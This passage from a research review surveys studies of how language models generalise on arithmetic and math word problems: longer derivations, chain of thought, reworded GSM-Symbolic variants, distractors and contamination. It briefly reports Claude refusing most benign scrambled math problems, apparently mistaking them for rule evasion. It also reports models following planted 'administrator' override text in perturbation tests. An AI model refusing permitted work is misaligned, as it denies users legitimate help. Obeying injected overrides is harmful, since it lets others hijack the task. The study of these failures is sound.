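In another experiment, GPT-3 could pass the addition of single digits to a program that made no arithmetic errors. GPT-3's accuracy on long sums rose a lot but still fell as the sums got longer, because it sometimes gave the program the wrong digits.

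Only one method, called a tutor, worked at every length. The model outputs a series of actions instead of digits, such as moving the cursor one column to the left, checking whether the number has ended, or adding the digits in the current column. With 15 examples, both GPT-3 and T5 got 100% on sums of up to 30 digits. The cursor keeps the place and a program does the adding, so the model only has to repeat the same few actions until the number ends. The result still shows that these models can repeat a routine far more times than in their examples, as long as something else keeps track of where they are.

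### Combining operations

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2023), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Capture Compositionality in Arithmetic Reasoning?*, tested whether T5 and BART can combine skills they have learned separately. The problems assign values to letters using addition, subtraction, and the larger or smaller of two numbers, and the model must find the value of one letter. The models got at least 99.5% right on each kind of problem they had trained on. The table shows their percentage accuracy on new kinds of problem before any training on those kinds.

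| Trained on | Tested on | T5, 250 million parameters | T5, 3 billion parameters | BART-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A=1+2, A=? and A=1, B=2, B=? | A=1+2, B=2+3, B=? | 42.0 | 51.7 | 33.8 |
| The same, and A=1, B=A, B=? | A=1+2, B=A+3, B=? | 24.1 | 27.5 | 21.1 |
| A=1+2, B=2+3, B=? | A=1+2, B=2+3, C=3+4, C=? | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.5 |
| A=1+2, B=A+3, B=? | A=1+2, B=A+3, C=B+4, C=? | 57.0 | 60.6 | 41.6 |

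The first row shows that T5 got only about half the problems right when the list contained two calculations, even though it could solve A=1+2 and pick the right letter from a list. Even that score may overstate its ability. Two of the four operations ask for the larger or the smaller number, which is already in the problem, so T5 could have got many of these right by copying. T5 had no trouble with a third calculation once it had trained on two, so length alone wasn't the difficulty. Replacing the letters with new ones made almost no difference, so the letters weren't the difficulty either.

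Kudo and colleagues argue that the models struggle to produce information that isn't in the input, such as the result of a sum. They replaced the arithmetic with operations on strings, such as joining 12 and 34 to get 1234, which need only copying. In a test with three separate operations, the largest T5 scored 35.9% with numbers and 86.9% with strings. But this was the most favorable of their six settings. When an operation had to use the value of another letter, as in B=A+3, the same model did worse with strings (12.3%) than with numbers (27.5%). Multi-step word problems routinely require looking up an intermediate result and calculating with it, which seems to be a separate difficulty.

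Training the models to write out their steps hardly helped with three separate sums, and accuracy on B=A+3 fell to zero. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models that wrote out their steps, because they had to get every step exactly right, while the others only needed the right answer.

When Kudo and colleagues then trained the models on the new combinations, the largest T5 very quickly learned to handle two separate sums but was much slower to learn the chain.

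### Shorter derivations and new symbols

Models like BERT can fail on easier problems too. In *A Symbolic Framework for Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning and Generalisation with Transformers*, Meadows, Valentino and colleagues (2023) used an algebra program to generate derivations, which are sequences of equations with a note on how each follows from earlier ones. The model has to judge whether the last equation is correct, so guessing gets 50%. They fine-tuned five models from the BERT family and compared them with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were given four examples in the prompt and couldn't write out steps.

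On derivations like those in training, the BERT models averaged 79.4% and GPT-4 77.8%. Replacing the variables with Greek letters, which doesn't change the math, lowered the BERT average to 71.7%, while GPT-4 was almost unchanged at 78.0%. Swapping the two sides of each equation had a similar effect on the BERT models and lowered GPT-4's score by about two points.

The difference is larger when the derivation gets shorter. The next table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of the five BERT models trained only on four-step derivations, and the accuracy of GPT-4 given four-step examples.

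| Steps in the derivation | BERT models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 3 | 72.2 | 76.0 |
| 2 | 54.2 | 77.5 |

GPT-4 does better on shorter derivations, as a person would. The BERT models also do better when derivations are one step shorter, but they are close to guessing when derivations are two steps shorter. Meadows and colleagues highlight a version of SciBERT whose F1 score on two-step derivations was 11, against 80 for GPT-4. The F1 score exaggerates the gap, because this model rejected nearly every derivation and so still got 52.7% right.

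In another test, Meadows and colleagues changed the note on the last step so that a wrong final equation became the right one and vice versa. GPT-4's accuracy dropped to 52.2%, below the BERT models' 64.7%. They attribute the drop to the examples in GPT-4's prompt, which illustrated the original operation and not the new one. If they are right, GPT-4 relied heavily on seeing the relevant operation in the prompt, at least when it had to answer immediately.

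### Chain of thought on unfamiliar tasks

Large models now usually write out their steps, known as chain of thought, which makes them much better at long problems. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) sorts problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, by the number of equations involved. Without chain of thought, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 45.5% of problems with one equation and 15.4% of those with seven or more. With chain of thought, it solved between 82% and 88% regardless of the number of equations.

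But a model may have learned to write steps the way BART learned to write three digits. Zhao, Tan and colleagues at Arizona State University tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), using models they trained from scratch on strings of letters. The problems use two transformations. One replaces every letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two transformations in a row, and the model writes out the steps before the answer.

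The models scored 100% on combinations they had trained on. On new combinations of the same two transformations, they failed in two ways, shown here in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace twice, replace and move, move and replace | Move twice | 100 | 0.01 |
| Replace and move, in one order | The same, in the other order | 0 | 100 |

In the first row, the steps were right, but the model's answer fit a familiar combination instead. In the second, the model followed the familiar order and got the right answer only because the order doesn't affect the result. In both cases, the answer did not depend properly on the steps. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

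Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought works only near the training distribution, and support this with a theorem:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Δ measures how far the test problems are from the training problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem gives their argument little support. For a combination that never occurs in training, Δ is 1, so the bound is more than 2B, although the loss can't exceed B. The bound allows for failure on new combinations but doesn't predict it, and it would also hold for a model that had learned both transformations perfectly.

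The experiments are stronger evidence, but one of them supports the opposite conclusion. The model learned a previously unseen combination when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models need similar patterns in training. It also suggests that the model had already learned most of what it needed and could reuse it.

### Do small models trained from scratch represent large ones?

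Zhao and colleagues also tested larger models, because a small network trained only on letter puzzles may be a poor guide to a large language model trained on many kinds of multi-step problems. They trained networks of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B on the same puzzles. All of them showed similar declines on new tasks, lengths and formats.

This answers the objection about size but only partly answers the one about experience. Fine-tuning on a few narrow puzzles can teach even a capable model to produce only the kind of output those puzzles require, just as arithmetic training made DistilBERT worse at language. It would be fairer to explain the two transformations to a large model in words and ask it to apply them in a new order.

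Model size may not be the main issue. The GPT-2 that Ye and colleagues trained from scratch was also small, yet it handled new solution outlines. Its training problems were extremely varied, whereas Zhao and colleagues' models were trained on at most three combinations of steps. A model can get three combinations right by learning a separate routine for each, but when there are a huge number, learning the individual steps is presumably easier.

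So the "mirage" result is best understood as a finding about narrow training data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test whether the result applies to commercial models, because outsiders don't know what those models were trained on. If a model solves an unusual problem, people can always suppose that its training data contained something similar enough. The hypothesis is only informative if researchers can specify in advance which problems are too different from the training data for the model to solve.

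### How far large models get

Several benchmarks avoid this difficulty by making problems longer until models fail. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2024) generates arithmetic word problems whose solutions can have any number of steps. GPT-4o's accuracy approached zero on the deepest problems of the harder type, in which a step may combine two results the model must first work out.

The reasoning model o1-preview also seemed to fail at a depth of seven, with 0.25% correct. But when Opedal and colleagues allowed it to write more, it got 76.5%, so it had failed mostly because it ran out of space. Even with a generous limit, o1 solved only 5% of the problems and DeepSeek-R1 11% when the researchers shuffled the sentences, although the order of the sentences doesn't affect the solution.

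*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from the first months of 2025, on 40 types of problem at about the level of the AIME, an American high-school competition. The models solved nearly all of the simplest versions and none of the most complex ones, although the solutions would have fit within their output limits.

Calculation errors weren't the main reason, at least when the task was finding the rank of a matrix, which Sun and colleagues examined closely. DeepSeek-R1 evidently knew the standard procedure for this but stopped using it as the problems got harder. In its failed attempts, the share of text devoted to calculation fell from about 65% on the easiest problems to below 40% on the hardest, while guesses about the answer took up more. The calculations it did carry out became more accurate. Its failure therefore differs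 from that of BART, which didn't have a procedure that worked for other lengths.

Sun and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training on easy logic puzzles raised its accuracy by 61 points on similar puzzles and by 53 on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Training on two skills separately rarely helped with problems that need both. In one example, the model practices finding the greatest common factor of two integers and the roots of a polynomial, and then has to find the greatest common factor of two polynomials. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that take more than doing one step after the other, so this failure is weaker evidence that models can't combine steps than T5's failure with two simple sums.

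Accuracy can fall as problems get longer even when a model has learned the procedure, because small errors accumulate over the steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would get through 50 steps in 61% of cases, while one that gets each step right 92% of the time would do so in under 2%. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), which tests five models on tasks with 5 to 50 steps, finds roughly this kind of decline. In two of its three kinds of task, the strongest models stayed above 92% per step over the whole range. A person working without notes would show a similar decline. The benchmark also found that 14.5% of correct answers followed reasoning that had departed from the expected steps, so final answers can make models look more reliable than they are.

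More recent models can solve longer problems before they fail. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) uses logic problems with two possible answers, so guessing gets 50%. Most of the models it tests decline sharply beyond a depth of 10. Claude Opus 4.7 does well up to 12 and is near chance at 22, while GPT-5.5 remains highly accurate up to 16 and declines at 20 to 22. These problems involve no arithmetic. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since then, so the limits will have changed.

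Training can also affect how well models cope with longer problems. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a model with only 4 billion parameters solved 40% of logic problems at a depth of 28 after reinforcement learning on problems of this kind. Only one of six much stronger models without such training did as well. However, there were only 30 problems at each depth, so 40% is 12 correct answers, and the small model also got worse as depth increased.

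Tools make a much bigger difference. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tests an OpenAI Sol model and an Anthropic Opus model on a task in which each step requires working out a rule from examples and then calculating with zeros and ones. Without tools, each model got 3 of 100 problems right at a depth of 127. At 255, one model got a single problem right and the other got none. With tools, a model got 44 of 50 right in a setting where accuracy had been 1% without them. The tool can carry out the calculation, but the model still has to work out what to calculate and pass it on correctly. In 2022, GPT-3 couldn't reliably pass on even the right pair of digits.

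## Do today's large models still fail when a familiar problem is reworded?

Moving the question to the front of a problem cut Graph2Tree's accuracy by more than half. By contrast, the strongest models tested in 2026 lose only a few points, if any, when a problem's wording, names or numbers change, though smaller models often lose much more. Researchers still disagree about why models go wrong when a problem contains an irrelevant fact, and about which of these failures are related to reasoning.

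### From equations to written solutions

Earlier fine-tuned solvers produced a bare equation for a calculator to evaluate. For GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues had people write out solutions in ordinary sentences and trained models to do the same. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution goes step by step from 8 dozen cookies to 96 cookies to 6 per person.

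The models also grew, from at most 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 to as many as 175 billion in the versions of GPT-3 that Cobbe and colleagues used. Written steps helped too. The version with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems after fine-tuning on full solutions, but only 5.2% when fine-tuned to give only the final answer. Having a second model pick the best of 100 attempts helped about as much as making the first model 30 times larger.

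Written steps also let researchers see where a solution went wrong, which a bare equation often doesn't.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

A model that works out a problem should change its answer when the correct answer changes, and only then. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, measured both halves of this requirement. In one of their problems, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, which makes 25. If the numbers become 10 and 15, the answer is still 25. If they become 12 and 20, it is 32. Write g for the correct result and r for the model's answer before the change, and g′ and r′ for the same things afterwards. The two measures are:

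sensitivity = share of cases with r′ ≠ r when g′ ≠ g

brittleness = share of cases with r′ ≠ r when g′ = g

A model should have high sensitivity and low brittleness. Stolfo and colleagues also replaced the story in each problem with one that needed either the same operation or a different one. They tested thirteen models, from a compressed GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3, on 744 problem templates from MAWPS, ASDiv-A and SVAMP, each with two or three numbers. The models had to answer without writing any steps.

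Size alone didn't help much at first. Even GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, changed its answer almost as often when it shouldn't have as when it should have. Davinci-003, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, did much better. On problems with two numbers, it changed its answer nearly every time the correct result changed, and only 17% of the time when the result stayed the same. New wording disturbed it more than new numbers did, while new numbers disturbed the smaller models more.

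With three numbers, however, its brittleness rose from 17% to 87%. Stolfo and colleagues call this unstable behavior, but it may have little to do with how the model read the problem. A problem with three numbers usually needs two operations, and the model had to carry out both before producing a single token. If it miscalculates, its wrong answers will vary with the numbers, which raises its measured brittleness. Cheng and colleagues later found that calculation is the main obstacle for models that can't write out steps.

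It is also unclear what made Davinci-003 better. In the LLaMA family, the gap between sensitivity and brittleness grew with size. Instruction training barely changed the gap, which was 9.0 points for the smallest LLaMA and 9.5 for Alpaca, an instruction-trained version of that model. OpenAI had not published enough about its training to settle the question.

### New names and numbers

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model fine-tuned with their method would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. Three years later, Google's Gemma 2 9B solved 85% with about a millionth as many parameters. Training methods had improved a great deal, but GSM8K had also been online the whole time, so its test problems could have been in the models' training data.

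In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, therefore made new versions of old problems. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, with conditions to keep the answers sensible (for example, a number of people had to be whole). They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 test sets of 100 problems. Each new version could be solved the same way as the original. They tested 25 models, giving each one eight solved examples and having it write out its own steps.

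The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the models. The last two columns are for versions of the problems with added text. o1-mini and o1-preview are OpenAI's first reasoning models.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Distractor added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
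| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems made little difference to most of these models, and none to GPT-4o. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, scores stayed close to those on the original problems; changing the numbers caused most of the decline.

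The column with two more conditions mainly tests the effect of length. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The longer version adds a third rate after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills, which lowers the price to $18. The smaller models did much worse on these longer problems, while o1-preview did about as well as before.

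Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data and aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning. Part of their evidence comes from changing the names and numbers in the problems. A model's score varied from one test set to the next, by more than 12 points between Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets. By their count, 21 of the 25 models also did better on the original problems than they typically did on the variants.

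The variation is smaller than it sounds, because each set has only 100 problems. If a model had a 79% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be around 18 points apart. Gemma's scores varied less than this, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that this is the wrong comparison. They argue that a solver should get either every version of a problem right or every version wrong, depending on whether it understands the problem, so its results shouldn't look like a series of coin tosses. This is reasonable, and it does follow that Gemma could solve some templates only some of the time. But people make slips too. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe people's scores would vary extremely little on such simple problems, but they didn't test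 any people.

### How solid is the drop?

The average decline is also less certain than it looks. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact, although a score on so few problems could easily be several points off. They acknowledge that the declines would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

In the full results, several models have exactly the same score on the variants as their instruction-trained versions, even where the scores on the original problems differ. Gemma 7B falls from 50% to 25.6%, for example, and its instruction-trained version from 33% to 25.6%. This looks like a copying error, so the largest decline from new names and numbers may not be real.

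*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeats the experiment with 20 of the open models. Its analysis takes into account that all versions of a problem share the same basic difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b · V + c · D + u

V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original problem, and u is the difficulty of the template. D is the sum of the logarithms of the numbers in the problem, a measure of how large they are. In the first analysis, which leaves out D, b is significantly different from zero for only 8 of the 20 models.

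The variants also contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues judged the difference minor. When the analysis includes D, being a variant no longer has a significant effect for four of the eight models. Those four may therefore do worse on the variants partly because the arithmetic is harder.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations that Gemma 2 9B wrote down and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a typical problem takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, this difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points. Gemma's score fell by 8 points, so this rough estimate leaves most of the decline unexplained.

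The variants may also be harder for the other 12 models, since an analysis of only 100 original problems can easily miss a decline of a few points. But the large number of models that declined is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 problems. If those problems happen to have slightly easier numbers than their variants, nearly every model will decline a little.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* also looks for the causes of the eight significant changes by altering the solved examples in the prompt. Phi-2's decline disappeared when it wrote a program and left the calculation to a computer, which points to weak arithmetic. Gemma 2B's disappeared when it first listed the known quantities under a heading, so it may have had trouble keeping track of them. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer at all when it had to use an unfamiliar layout. Reliance on learned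 patterns remained the most likely explanation only for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B. These diagnoses are tentative, since testing 20 models would produce about one significant result by chance, but they suggest that the same drop in accuracy can have different causes.

All of those models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested a newer model, Anthropic's small commercial Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants and their originals. Accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the variants. The model solved 18 problems only in the original version and 5 only in the new one. Since the 1,000 variants come from 100 templates, a few difficult templates could explain the whole decline.

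Arithmetic probably wasn't the cause this time. Kutakh also had the model write Python code for a computer to run, either all at once or step by step. Neither method reduced the decline, and the model made slightly more mistakes overall with both.

Some of the remaining errors may come from ambiguous problems. In one, Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn, then buys 60 more cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". This could mean 40 fewer than the 60 he bought or the 100 he now has. A reader can rule out 40 fewer than he had at first, because he would then buy no corn, but that reading might make sense with different numbers. When Kutakh tested 11 variants of this problem, the model got 2 wrong with written steps and 9 wrong with each of the two coding methods, although it had almost always solved the original.

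### Information that doesn't matter

The most widely discussed result in GSM-Symbolic comes from problems to which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a distractor, a statement that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because size doesn't affect the count. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

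Every model did much worse on these problems. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. Even o1-preview, which had handled longer problems well, lost 15 points. In one problem, it had to work out what Liam should pay for school supplies at today's prices. It was also told that prices were 10% lower last year, and it took 10% off, answering $261.90 instead of $291.

These mistakes resemble those the older solvers made on SVAMP, where they tended to use every number in the text. Mirzadeh and colleagues say the models turn statements into operations without understanding them. For example, the models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whether or not the discount applied.

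### When is a distractor really irrelevant?

Another possible explanation is that the models assumed the added details mattered. People don't usually mention that five kiwis were small unless it matters, so a reader might reasonably suspect that the small ones don't count. A 2026 replication tested this explanation. Apple hadn't released the problems with distractors, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distractors for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, guided by the published examples, and 945 of the resulting problems were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each distractor was irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant.

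GPT-5.5 accepted only 117 of the 945 distractors, or 12%. One accepted distractor was a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller purchase. One rejected distractor was that three of Qasim's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could change his score.

The replication used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o that was current when GSM-Symbolic came out. On the unfiltered problems, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. On the 117 accepted problems, it dropped by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o also did well once the doubtful distractors were removed, so progress since 2024 can't explain the small drop.

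This is a serious challenge to the original conclusion, but it has several weaknesses:

- **The filter may have removed the hard problems along with the unfair ones.** GPT-5.5 also rejected the remark that an item was on sale for €12 last month. A careful reader who has to use the current price would not be confused by this. If a language model calls a distractor ambiguous whenever it is tempting to language models, then the accepted problems will be easy for them by construction.
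- **The judges often disagreed.** Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the distractors and accepted 36% of them, three times as many. The agreement between the two was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is what one would expect from chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy held up on Claude's larger selection too, which is reassuring, but Claude had also written the distractors and was one of the models under test.
- **117 problems are few.** They are enough to rule out a drop of 30 points, but not one of 3 or 4.
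- **Nobody outside Apple can check the original distractors.** The new ones caused a similar drop, which suggests that they are similar, but Apple's could have been clearer or less clear.

The published examples don't all support the same side. The kiwi problem is a little odd, and a model might understandably leave out the small kiwis. But Liam's problem asks what he should pay now and gives current prices, so o1-preview's answer is wrong.

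Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested models with eight solved problems in the prompt, each containing a distractor that the solution ignored. A model that was merely unsure whether to use the additional information should have learned from these examples that it could ignore it, but Llama 3 8B did no better than before and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Ambiguity therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation for these small models. It may well be for larger ones, which are better at picking up conventions from a prompt.

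Neither study gave the problems to people, which would have been a useful comparison. The children who worked out a captain's age from his sheep and goats also used irrelevant numbers. If most adults subtracted the small kiwis, it would be hard to fault a model for doing the same.

A separate test from August 2026 gives some support to the replication. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) changed the same 100 GSM8K problems in several ways and to different degrees. Language models wrote the changes and checked that they left the answer the same. The next table shows accuracy in percent, weighted toward problems whose text changed more.

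| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Different layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Paraphrasing, which had badly hurt Graph2Tree, lowered each of these models' scores by less than 4 points. Irrelevant sentences hardly affected o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, but lowered the score of GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, by 21 points. The much weaker Phi-4-mini lost no points, so poor math ability alone doesn't explain why a model is easily distracted. The sentences may have been less distracting than Apple's, because an irrelevant remark about the same topic need not give a number for the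 thing the question asks about.

All four models had trouble with conflicting instructions, such as added text containing a hint to use the wrong operation or a supposed administrator's order to override the task. This differs from failing on a reworded problem, because a model may have interpreted the problem correctly but followed the wrong instruction.

Golsefid also made some problems impossible to answer. The models objected in more than 90% of cases when essential information was missing. But when the problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini objected only 7% to 8% of the time, and otherwise mostly carried out the calculation. Golsefid's prompt told the models to give a number, which may have encouraged them to do so, but they still objected to missing information under the same prompt. The problems with impossible premises are the closest parallel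 in the new tests to the captain's age problem. The results suggest that even fairly strong models may check whether they have all the numbers they need without checking whether the story makes sense.

### Failures of reading

Some tests make a problem hard to read without changing what it says. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 such changes to AIME competition problems. For example, they reversed the order of the words, alternated the words of two problems, or wrote the text into a grid that reads down one column and up the next. In most cases, the prompt explained the rule, and the model had to recover the problem before solving it.

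The average loss of accuracy varied enormously:

| Model | Average loss (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52 |
| Nemotron-7B | 53 |

Claude mostly refused to answer, so its loss has little to do with mathematics. Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety training leads Claude to treat scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules.

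The open models, Qwen and Nemotron, lose accuracy mostly because they fail to decode the text. All the models did fairly well with changes that keep the words intact, such as adding "not not" before a number or replacing a word with its opposite and explaining the swap. The open models did badly when the change broke words into separate characters. Qwen's accuracy fell to zero when the letters of two problems alternated. Scattered letters become a long string of tokens that rarely appear together in the model's training data.

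Even the direction of the text affects accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the lines of a grid ran alternately left to right and right to left, but only 65% when the text ran down and up the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from reading the text. Decoding also takes up part of the model's output limit. Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model reached that limit, so a model that used a lot of output on decoding could be marked wrong on a problem it could otherwise have solved.

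The researchers conclude that the open models' reasoning is too closely tied to standard formatting. But a model may fail because it can't read the altered text, even if it can reason well. To show that reasoning itself suffers, one would have to look only at cases in which the model recovered the text correctly.

Golikov and colleagues left the text of each problem unchanged but asked models to solve several unrelated problems in one response, and scored only the last one. All the open models they tested, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when they had to solve others first, while the commercial models were less affected. The wording can't explain the drop because it didn't change. In the open models whose attention they measured, about 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and later layers still went to the earlier problems. This fits their view that old solutions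 interfere with new ones, but they didn't test whether removing that attention would restore the accuracy.

### Alice's brother

The best evidence of a failure not caused by trouble with reading or arithmetic comes from a two-sentence problem. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is his sister too. The problem is unambiguous, though the number of brothers is a natural distractor.

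Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested many models on four versions of this problem that differed only in the numbers, none of them above seven. They asked each version at least 30 times. GPT-4o, the best of the ordinary chat models, got 59% right on average, and Claude 3 Opus 51%. Accuracy varied widely between versions. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another.

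To find the cause, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the first sentence and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original and needs the same addition. Models that had failed on the original problem did well on all three, whatever the numbers. The models could evidently parse the sentence, identify Alice as a girl, and add one, but they couldn't reliably combine these steps to count her brother's sisters.

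This suggests that the models had not worked out a general method for the problem, since such a method would work equally well whether Alice has three sisters or four. But the result is narrow because it rests on a few sets of numbers and a small family of similar problems, as Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge.

Reasoning models did better, but many still varied a lot. On a version about male and female friends, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions got 0.3%, although it scored 94% on MATH-500, which is much harder. With a score as low as 0.3%, the model must have been making the same kind of mistake nearly every time. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly and averaged above 70% across this and two harder versions.

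The study came out in January 2026, but all of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't show whether the leading models of late 2026 would still fail. A newer model's success on the original problem wouldn't settle the question either, because the problem has been public since mid-2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month later, solved nearly every version of it and also did well when Bob replaced Alice. But when Nezhurina and colleagues gave it an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob, its accuracy collapsed.

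## Are large models recalling solutions they have seen?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the published problem about Alice's brother than on the unpublished one, possibly because its training data included the published problem or discussions of it. Researchers call this contamination. When test problems or close copies of them end up in a model's training text, a high score may partly reflect memory.

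A model that has seen test problems in training may also have a general method for solving them, and the way to find out is to test it on new problems. Developers try to prevent contamination by removing training text that shares long strings of words with a test, but reworded copies can remain. Outsiders usually can't search the training text, so they look for indirect signs. *When Words Change the Model* (2025) tested whether three models could complete the descriptions of ten well-known problems from a public collection. GPT-4 completed four accurately, Claude 4 five and DeepSeek-R1 six, one of them possibly by luck. All three did worse at formulating the problems for a computer when the story changed.

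### Common and rare numbers

Even if a model has never seen a test problem, it may have seen the numbers in it more or less often. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied how much this matters for GPT-J, whose training text is public. They counted how often each number appears in that text, and then asked the model questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" after showing it a few solved examples. They measured the effect of frequency as a performance gap:

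Δ = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

The table gives results with eight solved examples. For the conversions, Razeghi and colleagues counted how often a number appears near the unit, such as 24 near "hours".

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 42.9 | 74.6 |
| Addition | 89.6 | 16.3 |
| Minutes to seconds | 49.9 | 72.1 |
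| Years to months | 45.4 | 55.0 |
| Decades to years | 99.6 | 0.0 |

The gap for multiplication is very large, and sorting the problems by how often the first number appears within a few words of the answer widens it to 86 points. One would expect this if GPT-J had partly memorized products from its training data.

Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the gap, which could also arise because common numbers are easier to multiply by. The first number in each multiplication was below 100, and the most common numbers in that range are probably small or round ones, such as 2 and 10. Size and roundness can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24. But 24 is also easier to break into factors, which could account for some of that difference.

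The gap was much smaller for addition and disappeared for converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero. GPT-J was also most accurate on these two tasks. Frequency therefore seems to matter most when a model has no reliable method. This fits the evidence that GPT-J adds by combining many general rules.

### A new exam

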